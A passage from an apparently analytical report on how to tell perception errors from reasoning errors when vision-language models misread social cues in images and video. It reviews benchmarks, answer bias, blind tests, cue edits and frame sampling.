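That correction supports the idea that the missed celebration caused the mistake, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The agent took 121 steps and also examined the scoreboard and the goal line, so it had more opportunity to reason as well as a better view. Input loss may also have affected the ordinary attempts, since the test reduced every frame to at most 768 pixels on its longer side, while the agent later cropped areas 900 pixels wide from the original.

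The other clip is a film of about 20 minutes in which a man approaches a couple in a theatre box. The question is what he notices that makes him approach them. In an ordinary attempt, GPT-6 Astra answered that the woman was peering at him through opera glasses. In fact, she drops her handkerchief and he comes to return it. When working as an agent, the model found the right ten seconds, enlarged the frames and saw the handkerchief fall.

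Guo and colleagues say the model replaced a detail a few pixels wide with a plausible story. Their example shows the wrong motive and the correction, but not whether the handkerchief was in the frames the model first received. The test allowed at most 500 frames per video, or one every 2.4 seconds for a film of this length. If the handkerchief took a second to fall, the chance that a frame caught it falling was about 42%. It may have stayed visible afterwards, but the mistake could easily be input loss rather than a perception error. It is also unclear whether the film contains any opera glasses, so the model may have either invented a cue or chosen the wrong one.

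The number of frames affects GPT-6 Astra's performance across the video tasks. It scored 51.7% with up to 500 frames and 33.8% with ten. Three other models lost between six and nine points, but with 234 videos, those drops are too small to be sure of.

Looking at a video again can also make a model's answer worse. In a clip of a woman taking objects from other workers, GPT-6 Astra at first correctly described her examining the objects and handing them back. When it ran as an agent and looked again, its answer still identified that she was checking their work, but left out that she returned the objects, and it failed the task. Some of the benchmark's failures are therefore answers that reach the correct social conclusion but omit part of what happened.

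### Sorting 8,573 failures

Guo and colleagues assigned a single main cause to each of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference", their middle category, and 5% to faulty logic. The few remaining responses gave no definite answer.

Claude Opus 5 assigned the labels using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, apparently without the image or video. Guo and colleagues checked the grading with two other judge models and found close agreement, but that check covered only whether answers were right, not why they were wrong.

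This makes the labels much weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 40 tokens, or a sentence or two. The reference answers are longer and usually mention the visible evidence. When a short wrong answer doesn't mention a phone and the reference answer does, "missed the decisive cue" is the obvious label, whether or not the model detected the phone.

The models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models failed, the judge model typically gave 80% of those models the same label. The models may well share a weakness, but the judge also read the same question and reference answer for every model on a given task, and that alone would make its labels more likely to agree.

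The table gives the most common causes of failure, as percentages of failures, for all tasks and for the two kinds of social task. "Theory of mind" covers what people believe, feel and intend, and "social roles" covers roles, norms and power.

| Cause | Class chosen by Guo and colleagues | All tasks | Theory of mind | Social roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | Perception | 20 | 22 | 40 |
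| Missed the decisive cue | Latent inference | 21 | 39 | 36 |
| Misread motion or sequence | Latent inference | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Misread intent, feeling or relationship | Latent inference | 4 | 23 | 11 |
| All other causes | Mixed | 47 | 4 | 8 |

Missed cues and misread movements would count as perception errors under the rule used in this report, as long as a viewer could point to them. Guo and colleagues put both in the middle class. On the other hand, they count a misidentified role as perception, although recognising that someone is a supervisor usually takes an inference. The totals depend heavily on these choices:

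| Way of counting | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with 41% in the middle class | 53% | 5% |
| The whole middle class counts as reasoning | 53% | 46% |
| Missed cues and misread motion count as perception, the rest of the middle class as reasoning | 82% | 17% |
| The whole middle class and all misidentifications count as reasoning | 33% | 66% |

The last row goes too far, because many of the misidentifications concern ordinary objects, but the labels don't separate objects from roles. The effect is even larger for theory of mind, where perception accounts for about 22% of the failures if the whole middle class counts as reasoning, and about 73% if missed cues and misread motion count as perception. The same labels can therefore support either diagnosis, and "53% perception" shouldn't be quoted without the definitions behind it.

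The agent runs can be used to check the labels. If looking more closely fixes only perception errors, failures labelled as missed cues should fall and failures labelled as misread intentions or feelings should stay about the same. Across the four set-ups, missed cues fell from 154 to 110 and misread intentions, feelings and relationships fell from 49 to 35, a drop of 29% in each case. Either many of the misread intentions began with something the model hadn't seen, or the agents' extra reasoning helped too. Both are plausible, and the extra reasoning was substantial: the agents built on Anthropic's models used at least twelve times as many thinking tokens as the same models did in ordinary attempts.

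GPT-6 Astra's score on theory of mind rose from 29% at the lowest reasoning setting to 45% at the highest, without any new frames. That is a gain of about eight tasks out of 51, with one attempt at each, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained only one task. Still, GPT-6 Astra's gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning hardly matters. Longer reasoning may have helped the model use its visual tokens better, or it may have helped the model draw better conclusions from what it had already perceived.

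### Who is looking at whom

Several of these failures depend on where someone is looking or what their hands are doing. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with about 1,000 questions on videos of several people. Each person has a numbered label, and a typical question is who Person 0 is looking at 2.7 seconds into the clip, or who Person 3 is pointing at.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three commercial models. Human checkers reviewed a sample of about a quarter of the test, and the bottom row gives the percentage of those questions they considered valid.

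| | Whom a person is looking at | All gaze questions | Gesture questions | Gaze and gesture combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 60.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.9 | 41.8 | 67.6 | 44.3 |
| Valid questions | 64.3 | 65.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 |

The bottom row is a serious problem. A gaze-estimation program produced the gaze labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the gesture labels and wrote the questions, which may also have given it an advantage. For about a third of the gaze questions, a person couldn't confirm the answer from the video.

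Even so, invalid questions can't explain all the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58% of the gaze questions wrong. Even if that included every invalid question, it would still have missed more than a third of the valid ones, or about 24% of all gaze questions. The figure is higher for the other two models. These models seem to make many mistakes about who is looking at whom, and a model that gets this wrong can easily misjudge who is being addressed or ignored.

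GRASP doesn't trace its errors to perception or reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that models whose reasoning traces named the right people tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.64. This doesn't show that identifying people correctly led to the better answers, because a generally better model would do better at both.

The training experiment is more informative. It rewarded models for naming the right participants in their reasoning traces, as well as for correct answers. With this training, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, improved from 38.3% to 50.4% on GRASP's test. Rewarding only correct answers and the right format raised its score to 41.1%.

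If confusion about who was involved were the main obstacle to social understanding, this training should also have helped on other tests of it. On three such tests, Qwen3-VL-8B and a second trained model improved by only 0.1 to 1.7 points. Two of those tests include working out whom a speaker is addressing and whom a pronoun refers to, so what people say may matter more in them than where they look. The models may also have learned skills specific to GRASP's style of question. Still, the small gains are a reason not to assume that better perception of people will lead to better conclusions about them.

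### Recordings from robots in homes

Most of the clips so far come from the internet, films or television. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) used recordings of social robots telling stories in people's homes during month-long trials. They gave the recordings to Gemini Robotics-ER, a vision-language model that Google adapted for robots, and asked whether the robot had made a social error, shown social skill or done neither.

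The model was right 29.6% of the time with only a transcript of the conversation, and 31.1% of the time with one still frame added. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time. Weiner and Korpan noticed that the model tended to interpret unremarkable moments as showing social skill, a mistake it can make from the transcript alone.

Adding the frame also lowered the model's score on another task, identifying social attributes such as how engaged a person was, from 38.2% to 34.2%. Weiner and Korpan suggest that a single frame may lead the model to focus on what is immediately visible rather than on what a person intends or feels, but they call this speculative and didn't trace individual errors.

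The model judged these recordings afterwards, so no robot acted on its answers. Weiner and Korpan are concerned about robots that would act on such answers. If a whole fleet relied on the same model, every robot could misjudge the same kind of person in the same way, and comparing their judgements wouldn't reveal the mistake.

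## Writing questions that score seeing and inferring separately

Failures like these are easier to trace if the evaluator writes two questions for each clip, one about a visual cue and one about the conclusion it supports, and decides the correct answers before testing any model. For the clip of the woman with the heavy box, the conclusion question is why her colleague reaches towards her. The cue question might be what her face does as she lifts the box, with four options: she smiles, she yawns, she shuts her eyes and draws back her lips, or her expression doesn't change.

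The model should answer the two questions in separate conversations. If it answers the cue question first, the options reveal that her face matters. If it answers the conclusion question first, it may then choose whichever cue fits that answer.

### The four outcomes

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, built a large set of such pairs for photographs. Paid workers wrote about 238,000 perception questions to go with 77,000 reasoning questions. For example, the reasoning question "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" goes with the perception question "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" Each pair has four possible outcomes, and the last column of the table gives the share of pairs with each one for Pythia, a leading model from 2018.

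| Cue answer | Conclusion | In the invented clip | What it suggests | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model reports the wince and says he wants to help | It probably read the clip correctly, though it may not have used the cue | 50.05% |
| Right | Wrong | It reports the wince and says he is calming her anger | A reasoning error, if the cue questions cover everything the conclusion needs | 17.40% |
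| Wrong | Right | It reports a smile and says he wants to help | A lucky guess, a language prior or the use of some other cue | 19.73% |
| Wrong | Wrong | It reports a smile and says he is congratulating her | A perception error, a mixed error or input loss | 12.83% |

Pythia's conclusion was wrong in 39% of the pairs where it got the cue wrong and in 26% of those where it got the cue right. Its propagation gap was therefore about 14 percentage points, though difficult photographs may have inflated it. Selvaraju and colleagues also report a "consistency" score, the share of right conclusions that come with a right cue answer, and Pythia scored 72%. *SOrT-ing VQA Models* (2020) uses this score too. The score helps catch models that are right for the wrong reasons, but it leaves out every wrong conclusion, so it can't diagnose failures.

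Pythia answered the cue question correctly in 57.6% of the cases where its conclusion was wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues count all of these as reasoning failures. That seems premature, because a conclusion may depend on several cues, and a model that gets one right may have missed another. They did check that the perception questions were enough to answer the reasoning questions, by giving workers the perception questions and answers without the photograph. At least two out of three workers reached the right conclusion for 89.3% of the questions, compared with 52% when workers had neither the photograph nor the answers.

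This check takes little work and is worth copying. But it covered all the perception questions for a conclusion, about three on average, while the four outcomes count each question separately. A failure is better evidence of a reasoning error when the model has answered every perception question for that conclusion correctly.

Guessing also makes the model's perception look better than it is. Suppose a cue question has *k* options, and a model that didn't read the cue picks one at random. If *c* is the share of right cue answers, the share of cases in which the model really read the cue is

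$$s = \frac{kc - 1}{k - 1}$$

After correcting for random guessing, Pythia's 57.6% score on the cue questions would mean that it had read the cue in only 15% of its failures if all the questions had been yes-or-no, and in 43% if they had all had four options. The correction is rough because real models don't guess at random, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a single yes-or-no question about a cue.

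### How VIBE guarantees the cue

Chakraborty and colleagues separated cues from their meanings in clips of television characters. They started with clips where two models had both misjudged the emotion. InternVL2 26B had worked from the video, and GPT-4o-mini had worked from two kinds of description written by InternVL2. They kept only mistakes that confused emotions that rarely occur together, such as joy and anger. GPT-4o then split InternVL2's descriptions into pairs of a visual cue and a statement about what the cue meant.

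Two to four annotators checked each pair. They named the speaker's emotion, then decided whether the cue was in the clip. They judged the statement about the cue's meaning only if the cue was there. This order matters because an annotator who starts with "her smile shows that she is happy" may reject it without recording whether she smiled.

The annotators agreed 74.5% of the time on whether a cue was present, where chance would give 50%, and 52.8% of the time on its meaning, where chance would give 33%. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, that is 0.49 for cues and 0.29 for meanings. They agreed more about what was visible than about what it meant, but still disagreed about whether a cue was present in a quarter of cases. For the final dataset, Chakraborty and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least two annotators fully agreed about both the cue and its meaning.

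The dataset, also called VIBE, has 994 items from 433 clips. In each item, the model receives a clip, a cue that is definitely in it and two statements about what the cue means. For the tearful man whose partner comforts him, the model would receive the cue that he is smiling and have to decide whether the smile shows joy or sadness. Because the smile is in the clip, a wrong answer can't come from the model inventing it.

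The question doesn't mention the tears, so a model could answer it wrongly because it overlooked them. A separate question about the tears would show whether it had.

### Why a score of 75% is misleading

GPT-4o-mini scored highest of the six models tested, at 75.3%. Two people who answered 100 items each scored 92.5%. But the models' scores varied widely depending on how the two options were produced.

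One option in every item is a statement from InternVL2's description. Chakraborty and colleagues paired it with a false alternative if annotators had judged it correct, and with a true one if annotators had judged it wrong. The alternative either named a different emotion or negated the statement. The item counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Original statement | Alternative | Items | Six models, % correct | People, % correct |
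|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Different emotion | 372 | 74.5–93.5 | 94.7 |
| Right | Negation | 373 | 78.8–97.3 | 95.2 |
| Wrong | Different emotion | 122 | 13.1–31.1 | 88.9 |
| Wrong | Negation | 127 | 5.5–29.1 | 81.8 |

When the original statement was wrong, every model did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Difficulty with negation probably explains part of this. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary questions about pictures into negated ones, such as "Who did not write this book?" The best of 20 models fell from 92.2% to 72.7% accuracy, and the average drop was about 30 points. On one set of pictures in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative.

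Negation can't be the whole explanation, because the models did almost as badly when the right option named a different emotion. More generally, the models may have favored the usual meaning of a cue. Smiles usually mean joy, and a statement written by a model is likely to follow that pattern. A model could then choose the original statement without using the clip.

The original statement was right in 745 of the 994 items, so always choosing it would score 74.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.3%, which is three more correct answers. The five open models all scored between 72.8% and 74.1% when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Chakraborty and colleagues used negation in half the items so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing or always avoiding negation, but they didn't balance how often the original statement was right.

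One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across groups of items with different right answers, weighting each group equally. GPT-4o-mini was correct on 92.3% of the items where the original was right and 24.1% of those where it was wrong, so its balanced accuracy was 58%. People scored about 90% by the same measure, although their results on the last two rows probably rest on about 25 answers each. The gap between people and the model is therefore about 32 points, compared with 17 by the headline score, which makes the models look better at interpreting cues than they are.

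A preference for one answer can also hide real ability. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how familiar two people are with each other. The best models matched human accuracy overall, but favoured the answer "stranger". It recommends statistics from signal detection theory, which separate a preference for one answer from the ability to tell cases apart. With *H* for the rate of choosing the original statement when it is right and *F* for the rate of choosing it when it is wrong, that ability is

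$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A score of zero means that the model chose the original equally often whether or not it was right. On VIBE, GPT-4o-mini scores about 0.7, people about 2.7 and InternVL2 26B almost exactly zero. InternVL2 had an unfair disadvantage, since the dataset came from its own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini could tell right statements from wrong ones to some extent, but far less well than people.

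### What VIBE's error shares measure

The checked descriptions also give an estimate of how often each kind of error occurred. Of more than 1,200 cues on which the annotators agreed, 27.3% weren't in the clip. InternVL2 misinterpreted 27.5% of the rest, or 20.0% of all the cues. The remaining 52.7% were in the clip and correctly interpreted.

Among all the checked cues, hallucination was more common than misinterpretation, and cues with no error were more common than either. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless describe misinterpretation as the most common failure, based on a further analysis that grouped cues by type, such as smiles or eye movements, and estimated how each group contributed to wrong emotion labels. Their description may well be true of some groups.

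All these cues came from clips in which the models had misjudged the emotion, so the percentages don't measure how often InternVL2 hallucinates or misinterprets cues in general. They are also weak evidence about newer models, which may make different mistakes.

The list also leaves out any cues that InternVL2 missed, because the annotators checked only the cues it had reported. If it described a man's raised hand correctly but missed his tears, the list would include the hand as a correct cue and omit the tears. Some of the 52.7% may come from clips like that, where a missed cue caused the error. In other clips, the emotion may have been clear only from the dialogue. To count missed cues, an evaluator needs a list that people have written from the clip without starting from the model's description.

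### Starting from human explanations

*SOCIAL GENOME* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to such a list. For each question about the people in a one-minute video, annotators explained step by step how the evidence led to the answer. The dataset has 1,486 explanations with 5,777 steps. Annotators also marked whether each step referred to something visible, someone's words or a tone of voice, and whether it relied on outside knowledge. For example, "the woman takes a step back with her mouth wide open" is a visual cue, while "the woman is surprised" also requires knowledge of how people show surprise.

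An evaluator could turn the purely visual steps into cue questions and keep the original question to test the conclusion. This wouldn't work for every item, because 23% of the explanations don't mention a visual cue. Many steps also mix observation with interpretation. About 88% of the steps refer to something seen or heard and 51% use outside knowledge, so at least 39% do both. An evaluator would have to rewrite "he gives a triumphant high five" as "he raises his arm and slaps the other man's palm" before using it to test perception.

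The annotators also knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations. In pilot studies, Mathur and colleagues compared explanations written with and without the answer, and found no difference in detail, structure or coherence. Still, someone who knows that a woman is hurt will look for signs of pain, and may leave out a cue that points the other way. Other people, who answered the questions without the key, were right 85.3% of the time, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 74.4%.

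The benchmark scores a model's explanation partly by how similar its steps are in meaning to those written by a human annotator. This tests perception poorly, because a model gets little credit for a true cue that the annotator didn't mention. Questions about specific cues avoid this problem.

*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contains a smaller but newer set of records. For each of 216 clips of people talking, annotators wrote down what the speaker wanted, the visible and audible cues, and how those cues supported their interpretation. The team uses the records to score the replies of animated digital characters, but an evaluator could also use them to write paired questions.

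### Why separate averages aren't enough

Many benchmarks have both perception and social questions but report only an average score for each type. In *CineMME* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.4% on perception questions and 68.0% on social questions. The six people who answered a sample of 161 questions scored 89.2% and 78.3%, a similar drop of about 11 points. The model's lower social score may therefore reflect questions that are harder for everyone rather than a particular weakness in inference.

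*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, November 2026) divides 24 tasks into three levels. Level 1 is about who is speaking, level 2 is mostly about who is talking to whom, and level 3 is about how this changes during the clip. On the main tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.7% at level 1, 74.5% at level 2 and 46.9% at level 3. It did slightly better at deciding whom someone was addressing or mentioning than at deciding who was speaking, even though the levels appear to progress from perception to inference.

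This doesn't mean that Gemini can skip the first step, because the levels use different questions with different numbers of options, including one level 3 task with 13. The averages also don't show whether the model misidentified the speaker in the same clips where it got the addressee wrong. Du and colleagues often wrote several questions about one clip, so an evaluator should be able to pair the answers and count the four outcomes. The evaluator would still have to rule out input loss, since Gemini received one frame per second at a low resolution setting.

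Their results also show that answer bias can affect questions about simple facts. One task is to decide whether the person wearing the camera is speaking, someone else is speaking or nobody is. The open model video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B scored 79.2%, ahead of Gemini's 71.7%. But it recognised the wearer as the speaker in only one of 18 cases, while Gemini did so in 16. Gemini was biased on another task, judging whether the wearer was taking part in a conversation. It scored 85.0%, but its balanced accuracy was 64.2% because it wrongly answered yes in 101 of the 150 cases where the wearer wasn't taking part.

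Training can make this worse. After training on MSIU-Bench's own questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gained 30.8 points in accuracy on the main tasks but only 2.6 points in balanced accuracy. Most of its improvement apparently came from learning which answers were common.

A model's answers may also conflict when the wording changes. In a clip of people playing dominoes, MiniCPM-o 4.5 correctly chose the category for someone speaking to the camera wearer and picked a correct description of the scene. But when asked whether another person was speaking to the wearer, it answered no. This would have looked like a perception error to an evaluator who used only the yes-or-no question. Evaluators can make this misdiagnosis less likely by asking about each decisive cue in two formats and setting aside clips where the answers conflict.

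### Disagreement, culture and leaks

Most of these teams removed items on which people disagreed, which makes scoring easier but leaves out many of the situations where social judgements are difficult. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some hard cases this way. Disagreement about cues is better treated differently from disagreement about what the cues mean. If annotators can't agree whether a woman winced, the clip can't show whether a model misread her face, so it should be removed. If they all see the wince but disagree about whether she is in pain or embarrassed, the clip is still a good test of perception. To score the model's inference, the evaluator can accept either answer or compare the model's answers with the spread of human ones.

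Annotators may all agree because they share a culture. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group isn't evidence that everyone would draw the same inference. For example, the people who wrote SOCIAL GENOME's explanations all lived in the United States. VIBE's annotators included native speakers of both English and Chinese, the languages of its clips. At least some annotators should share the background of the people on screen, and the results should show whether different groups gave different answers.

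*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses mime because people interpret it much more uniformly than other non-verbal communication. A few mimed clips could therefore serve as a control. If a model does well on them and badly on ordinary gestures, part of the reason may be that people disagree about what those gestures mean.

Some cues have no particular meaning, as when a man touches his nose because it itches. In *Mind the Motions* (2025), which has separate tasks for detecting and explaining body language, annotators chose interpretations from a dictionary of 407 types of cue. They could also mark a cue as visible but not tied to any mental state. Conclusion questions should have an option like this, because models tend to interpret every cue. A dictionary makes answers more consistent, but it may also apply one culture's meanings to everyone.

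It also helps to ask what the model knows about emotions in general. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) includes questions about both the psychology and the perception of emotion. If a model says in answer to a text question that people sometimes smile when they are sad, but takes the tearful man's smile for joy, teaching it more facts about smiles is unlikely to help.

The wording of a question can give away the cue. "Why is he comforting her?" implies that she is upset, so a more neutral wording would be "Why does he reach towards her?" Answer options can also give away the cue, for example if only the correct one mentions pain. Cue questions should avoid phrases like "a sad smile", which already contain the interpretation. An evaluator who asks "Does she wince?" should also ask it about clips in which nobody winces, because otherwise a model that always answers yes will get a perfect perception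 score.

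## Checking that the model received and used the picture

Even well-written questions can't show where a failure began if the model answered them without using the picture or never received the decisive video frame. An evaluator should rule out both problems before blaming perception or reasoning. They can do this by removing the picture, changing the decisive cue in it and, for video, controlling which frames the model gets.

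### Removing the picture

In a blind test, the model gets the same question without the picture. Guo and colleagues ran one on all 522 tasks of Humanity's Sixth Sense, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. On the social tasks, it fell from 46.1% to 4.8%. Language priors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the model's score with pictures.

Most of the blind successes look like guesses. Over three attempts, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. If it had answered by coin toss, it would have passed about ten of those 67 every time. Guo and colleagues quote four of the answers that passed once and failed later. Three were to questions with two options, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. The fourth question mentioned a muddy channel and rescue workers, which gave away the answer. The model replied that a flash flood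 or mudflow had carved the channel, and cited uprooted trees and broken logs that it couldn't have seen.

The 6.6% may be somewhat too low, because the blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks without the images. The model did worse on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. A blind test should therefore use exactly the same prompt as the ordinary test.

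Models often describe pictures that nobody gave them. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, such as what number a license plate showed. With ordinary prompts, the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas plate number. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to at least 90% for most of them. A failed upload can therefore look just like a perception error, and asking the model to look carefully won't reveal it.

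On six benchmarks, including the widely used video test Video-MME, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their ordinary accuracy without the pictures. This ratio overstates how well the models can answer without pictures, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the picture and 50% by guessing without it has kept 62.5% of its accuracy. Still, a high score without the pictures is a serious problem for any attempt to separate perception from reasoning.

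In the clip of the woman with the heavy box, a model might choose the wince without seeing her face, because people often wince when they lift something heavy. It might also guess that her colleague wants to help. If both guesses are right, it gets full marks for perception and inference without having done either. If it guesses the wince correctly but gets the colleague's motive wrong, the result looks like a reasoning error, even though the model never saw the wince it supposedly misinterpreted.

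The blind score also gives a better correction for guessing than the number of options does. Let *a* be the accuracy with the picture and *b* the accuracy without it. If the model falls back on its blind answer whenever it fails to read the cue, the share of cases in which it really read the cue is

$$s = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

The correction for random guessing is the special case where *b* is one divided by the number of options. If a model scores 80% on the cue questions with the picture and 70% without it, it read the cue in a third of cases. In this example, an error of three points in *a* changes *s* by ten points. The estimate also assumes that the cue is equally easy to read whether or not the model's expectation is right, which may not hold for unusual clips.

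One remedy is to drop the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models got right that way, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. The models' ranking then changed on two of the three. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

GPT-5.1 may read microscope images better than that fall to 15.4% suggests. The questions have up to five options, so random guessing would average at least 20%. The filter removes questions where the model's expectation happens to be right and keeps those where it is wrong, so the remaining set is unusually misleading. It also removes many questions that a model merely guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions. A gentler filter drops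 only the questions that the model answers correctly more often than chance over several tries without the picture.

Comparing a model's answers to a single question with and without the clip is also useful. If both answers are that the colleague is reaching for the box, the model's expectation is enough to explain them. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the clip, because it may have processed the clip and found nothing that changed its answer.

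A model answering blind may also rely on more than the wording of the question. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that models sometimes form an internal picture of something that isn't there and answer from that. They call this a hypothesis, and base it on patterns in the internal activity of two open models. If they are right, rewording a question to remove its hints won't always stop a model from answering it blind.

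### Changing only the decisive cue

A blind test can show that a model needs the picture, but not which part of it matters. To test that, an evaluator changes only the detail that determines the correct answer, so that the correct answer changes, and asks the same question again. A model that relies on that detail should change its answer too.

Guan, Liu and colleagues established this method for vision-language models in *HallusionBench* (2023). Their test has 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand. On one map they swapped Delaware and Arizona, and GPT-4V still answered as if Delaware were the farthest north. A model got credit for a question only if it was right for every version of the image. GPT-4V did this for 31.42% of the questions. All but one of the other 14 models scored below the 15.6% that random answers got.

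Guan and colleagues also sorted the failures with a decision tree. If a model was right about the original image and gave the same answer for the edited version, they attributed the failure to its prior knowledge. They put 22% of GPT-4V's failures in this category, classed 46% as "visual illusion", and classed the rest as mixed or uncertain. But their definition of visual illusion includes both failing to read an image and failing to reason about it correctly, so the 46% doesn't measure perception errors alone.

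Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *VFaith*, focused more directly on the cues behind an inference. They took multiple-choice questions from two existing benchmarks and had models list the visual cues that led to each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed a change to one cue that would make a different option correct, and the image generator GPT-Image-1 made the edit. People checked each edited picture. The paper's text gives 644 pairs, but its categories add up to 664.

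Another 91 questions asked what the altered cue now looked like. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent. The fourth column covers only the questions that a model got right before the edit and wrong after it, and gives the share where the model repeated its old answer.

| Model | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | Repeated the old answer | Right about the altered cue |
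|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.0 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 46.2 |

The drops are modest for every model here except InternVL3, so the models usually followed the edit. When they went wrong, they mostly kept the old answer. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would do that only a third of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised similar questions or relied too heavily on familiar patterns. Some pictures may also have contained a second cue that still supported the old answer, a problem the team noticed and tried to fix by hand.

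The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 83% of the questions about edited pictures correctly, but identified the altered cue only 42% of the time. The 91 cue questions may be harder, because they used a selected set of pictures and their options were built from the cues before and after the edit. Of the five models, InternVL3 did best on the cue questions but lost the most accuracy after the edits. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the models that kept their old answers missed the change or saw it and disregarded it. To find out, an evaluator needs a cue question for every edited picture.

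### Newer models and altered pictures

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 687 pairs of pictures, mostly computer-drawn puzzles. It reports how often a model solved both pictures in a pair, and a "collapse rate", which is how often the model gave the same answer to both, among the pairs where it got at least one right.

GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 23.3% of the pairs and had a collapse rate of 50.6%. GPT-5.5 solved 78.6% and had a collapse rate of 5.8%. Newer models seem much less likely to stick to an answer after the evidence has changed. The two measures need to be read together, since Kimi K2.6 had a collapse rate of only 2.9% but solved just 41.6% of the pairs. Its answers usually changed with the picture, so most of its failures must have another cause, such as misreading the new picture or reasoning badly from it. However, blank answers don't count as repeats,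 which may have made its collapse rate misleadingly low.

The two pictures should go into separate conversations. When Zhu and colleagues showed both pictures in turn in the same conversation, the share of pairs Qwen3.6-Plus solved fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score hardly changed. A model may repeat the answer it has just given for reasons largely unrelated to how well it perceives the second picture.

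Strong expectations can still override what a picture shows when the model is small. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Qwen model counted features such as an animal's legs in 197 pairs of pictures, each made up of a normal picture and an edited version. It was right about 138 of the normal pictures and six of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the normal picture right, it gave the same familiar number for the edited one.

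*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) counts wrong answers that match an object's usual appearance separately from other wrong answers, because not every wrong answer to an edited picture comes from expectation. In the same study, giving models the original picture alongside the edited one didn't reliably help, which suggests that some models keep answering from expectation even when they could compare the two.

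An edit can also change more than the evaluator intended, because image generators leave small traces that a model may react to. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) changed only the property in question, for example turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. It also used the same generator to make the unaltered pictures, so that both versions would have similar traces. It kept a picture only if two annotators who didn't know the intended answer both gave that answer.

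A harmless edit makes a good control, because even small variations in an image can change a model's answer. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a procedure for finding cases where this happens. In the office clip, the evaluator could change the colour of the box as well as the woman's expression. If the answers change in 60% of clips after the expression is edited and in 15% after the box is edited, only about 45 percentage points can be attributed to the expression.

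VFaith and VisualFLIP both use still pictures. Editing a wince in a video is harder, because the face has to look right in every frame. It is easier to cut out the half second in which the woman winces. The remaining clip shows a man reaching towards her with a box, and if the model had relied on the wince, its confidence that she is hurt should drop. As a control, the tester can cut half a second from another part of the video.

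### Checking which frames arrived

For video, the simplest check is to save the frames exactly as the model received them and ask a person to answer from those frames alone. If the person can't, the failure is input loss and isn't evidence about the model's perception or reasoning. With services that choose the frames themselves and don't reveal which ones they used, the evaluator can extract the frames and send them as images instead.

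When there are too many clips to inspect, an estimate still helps. Suppose a 60-second clip contains a half-second glance, and the model receives 32 evenly spaced frames. The frames are about 1.9 seconds apart, so if the glance could come at any time, the chance of catching it is about 27%. Now suppose that a question with four options depends entirely on the glance. A model with perfect perception and perfect reasoning would answer correctly whenever a frame caught the glance, and guess correctly in a quarter of the other cases. It would score

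$$0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.25 \approx 0.45$$

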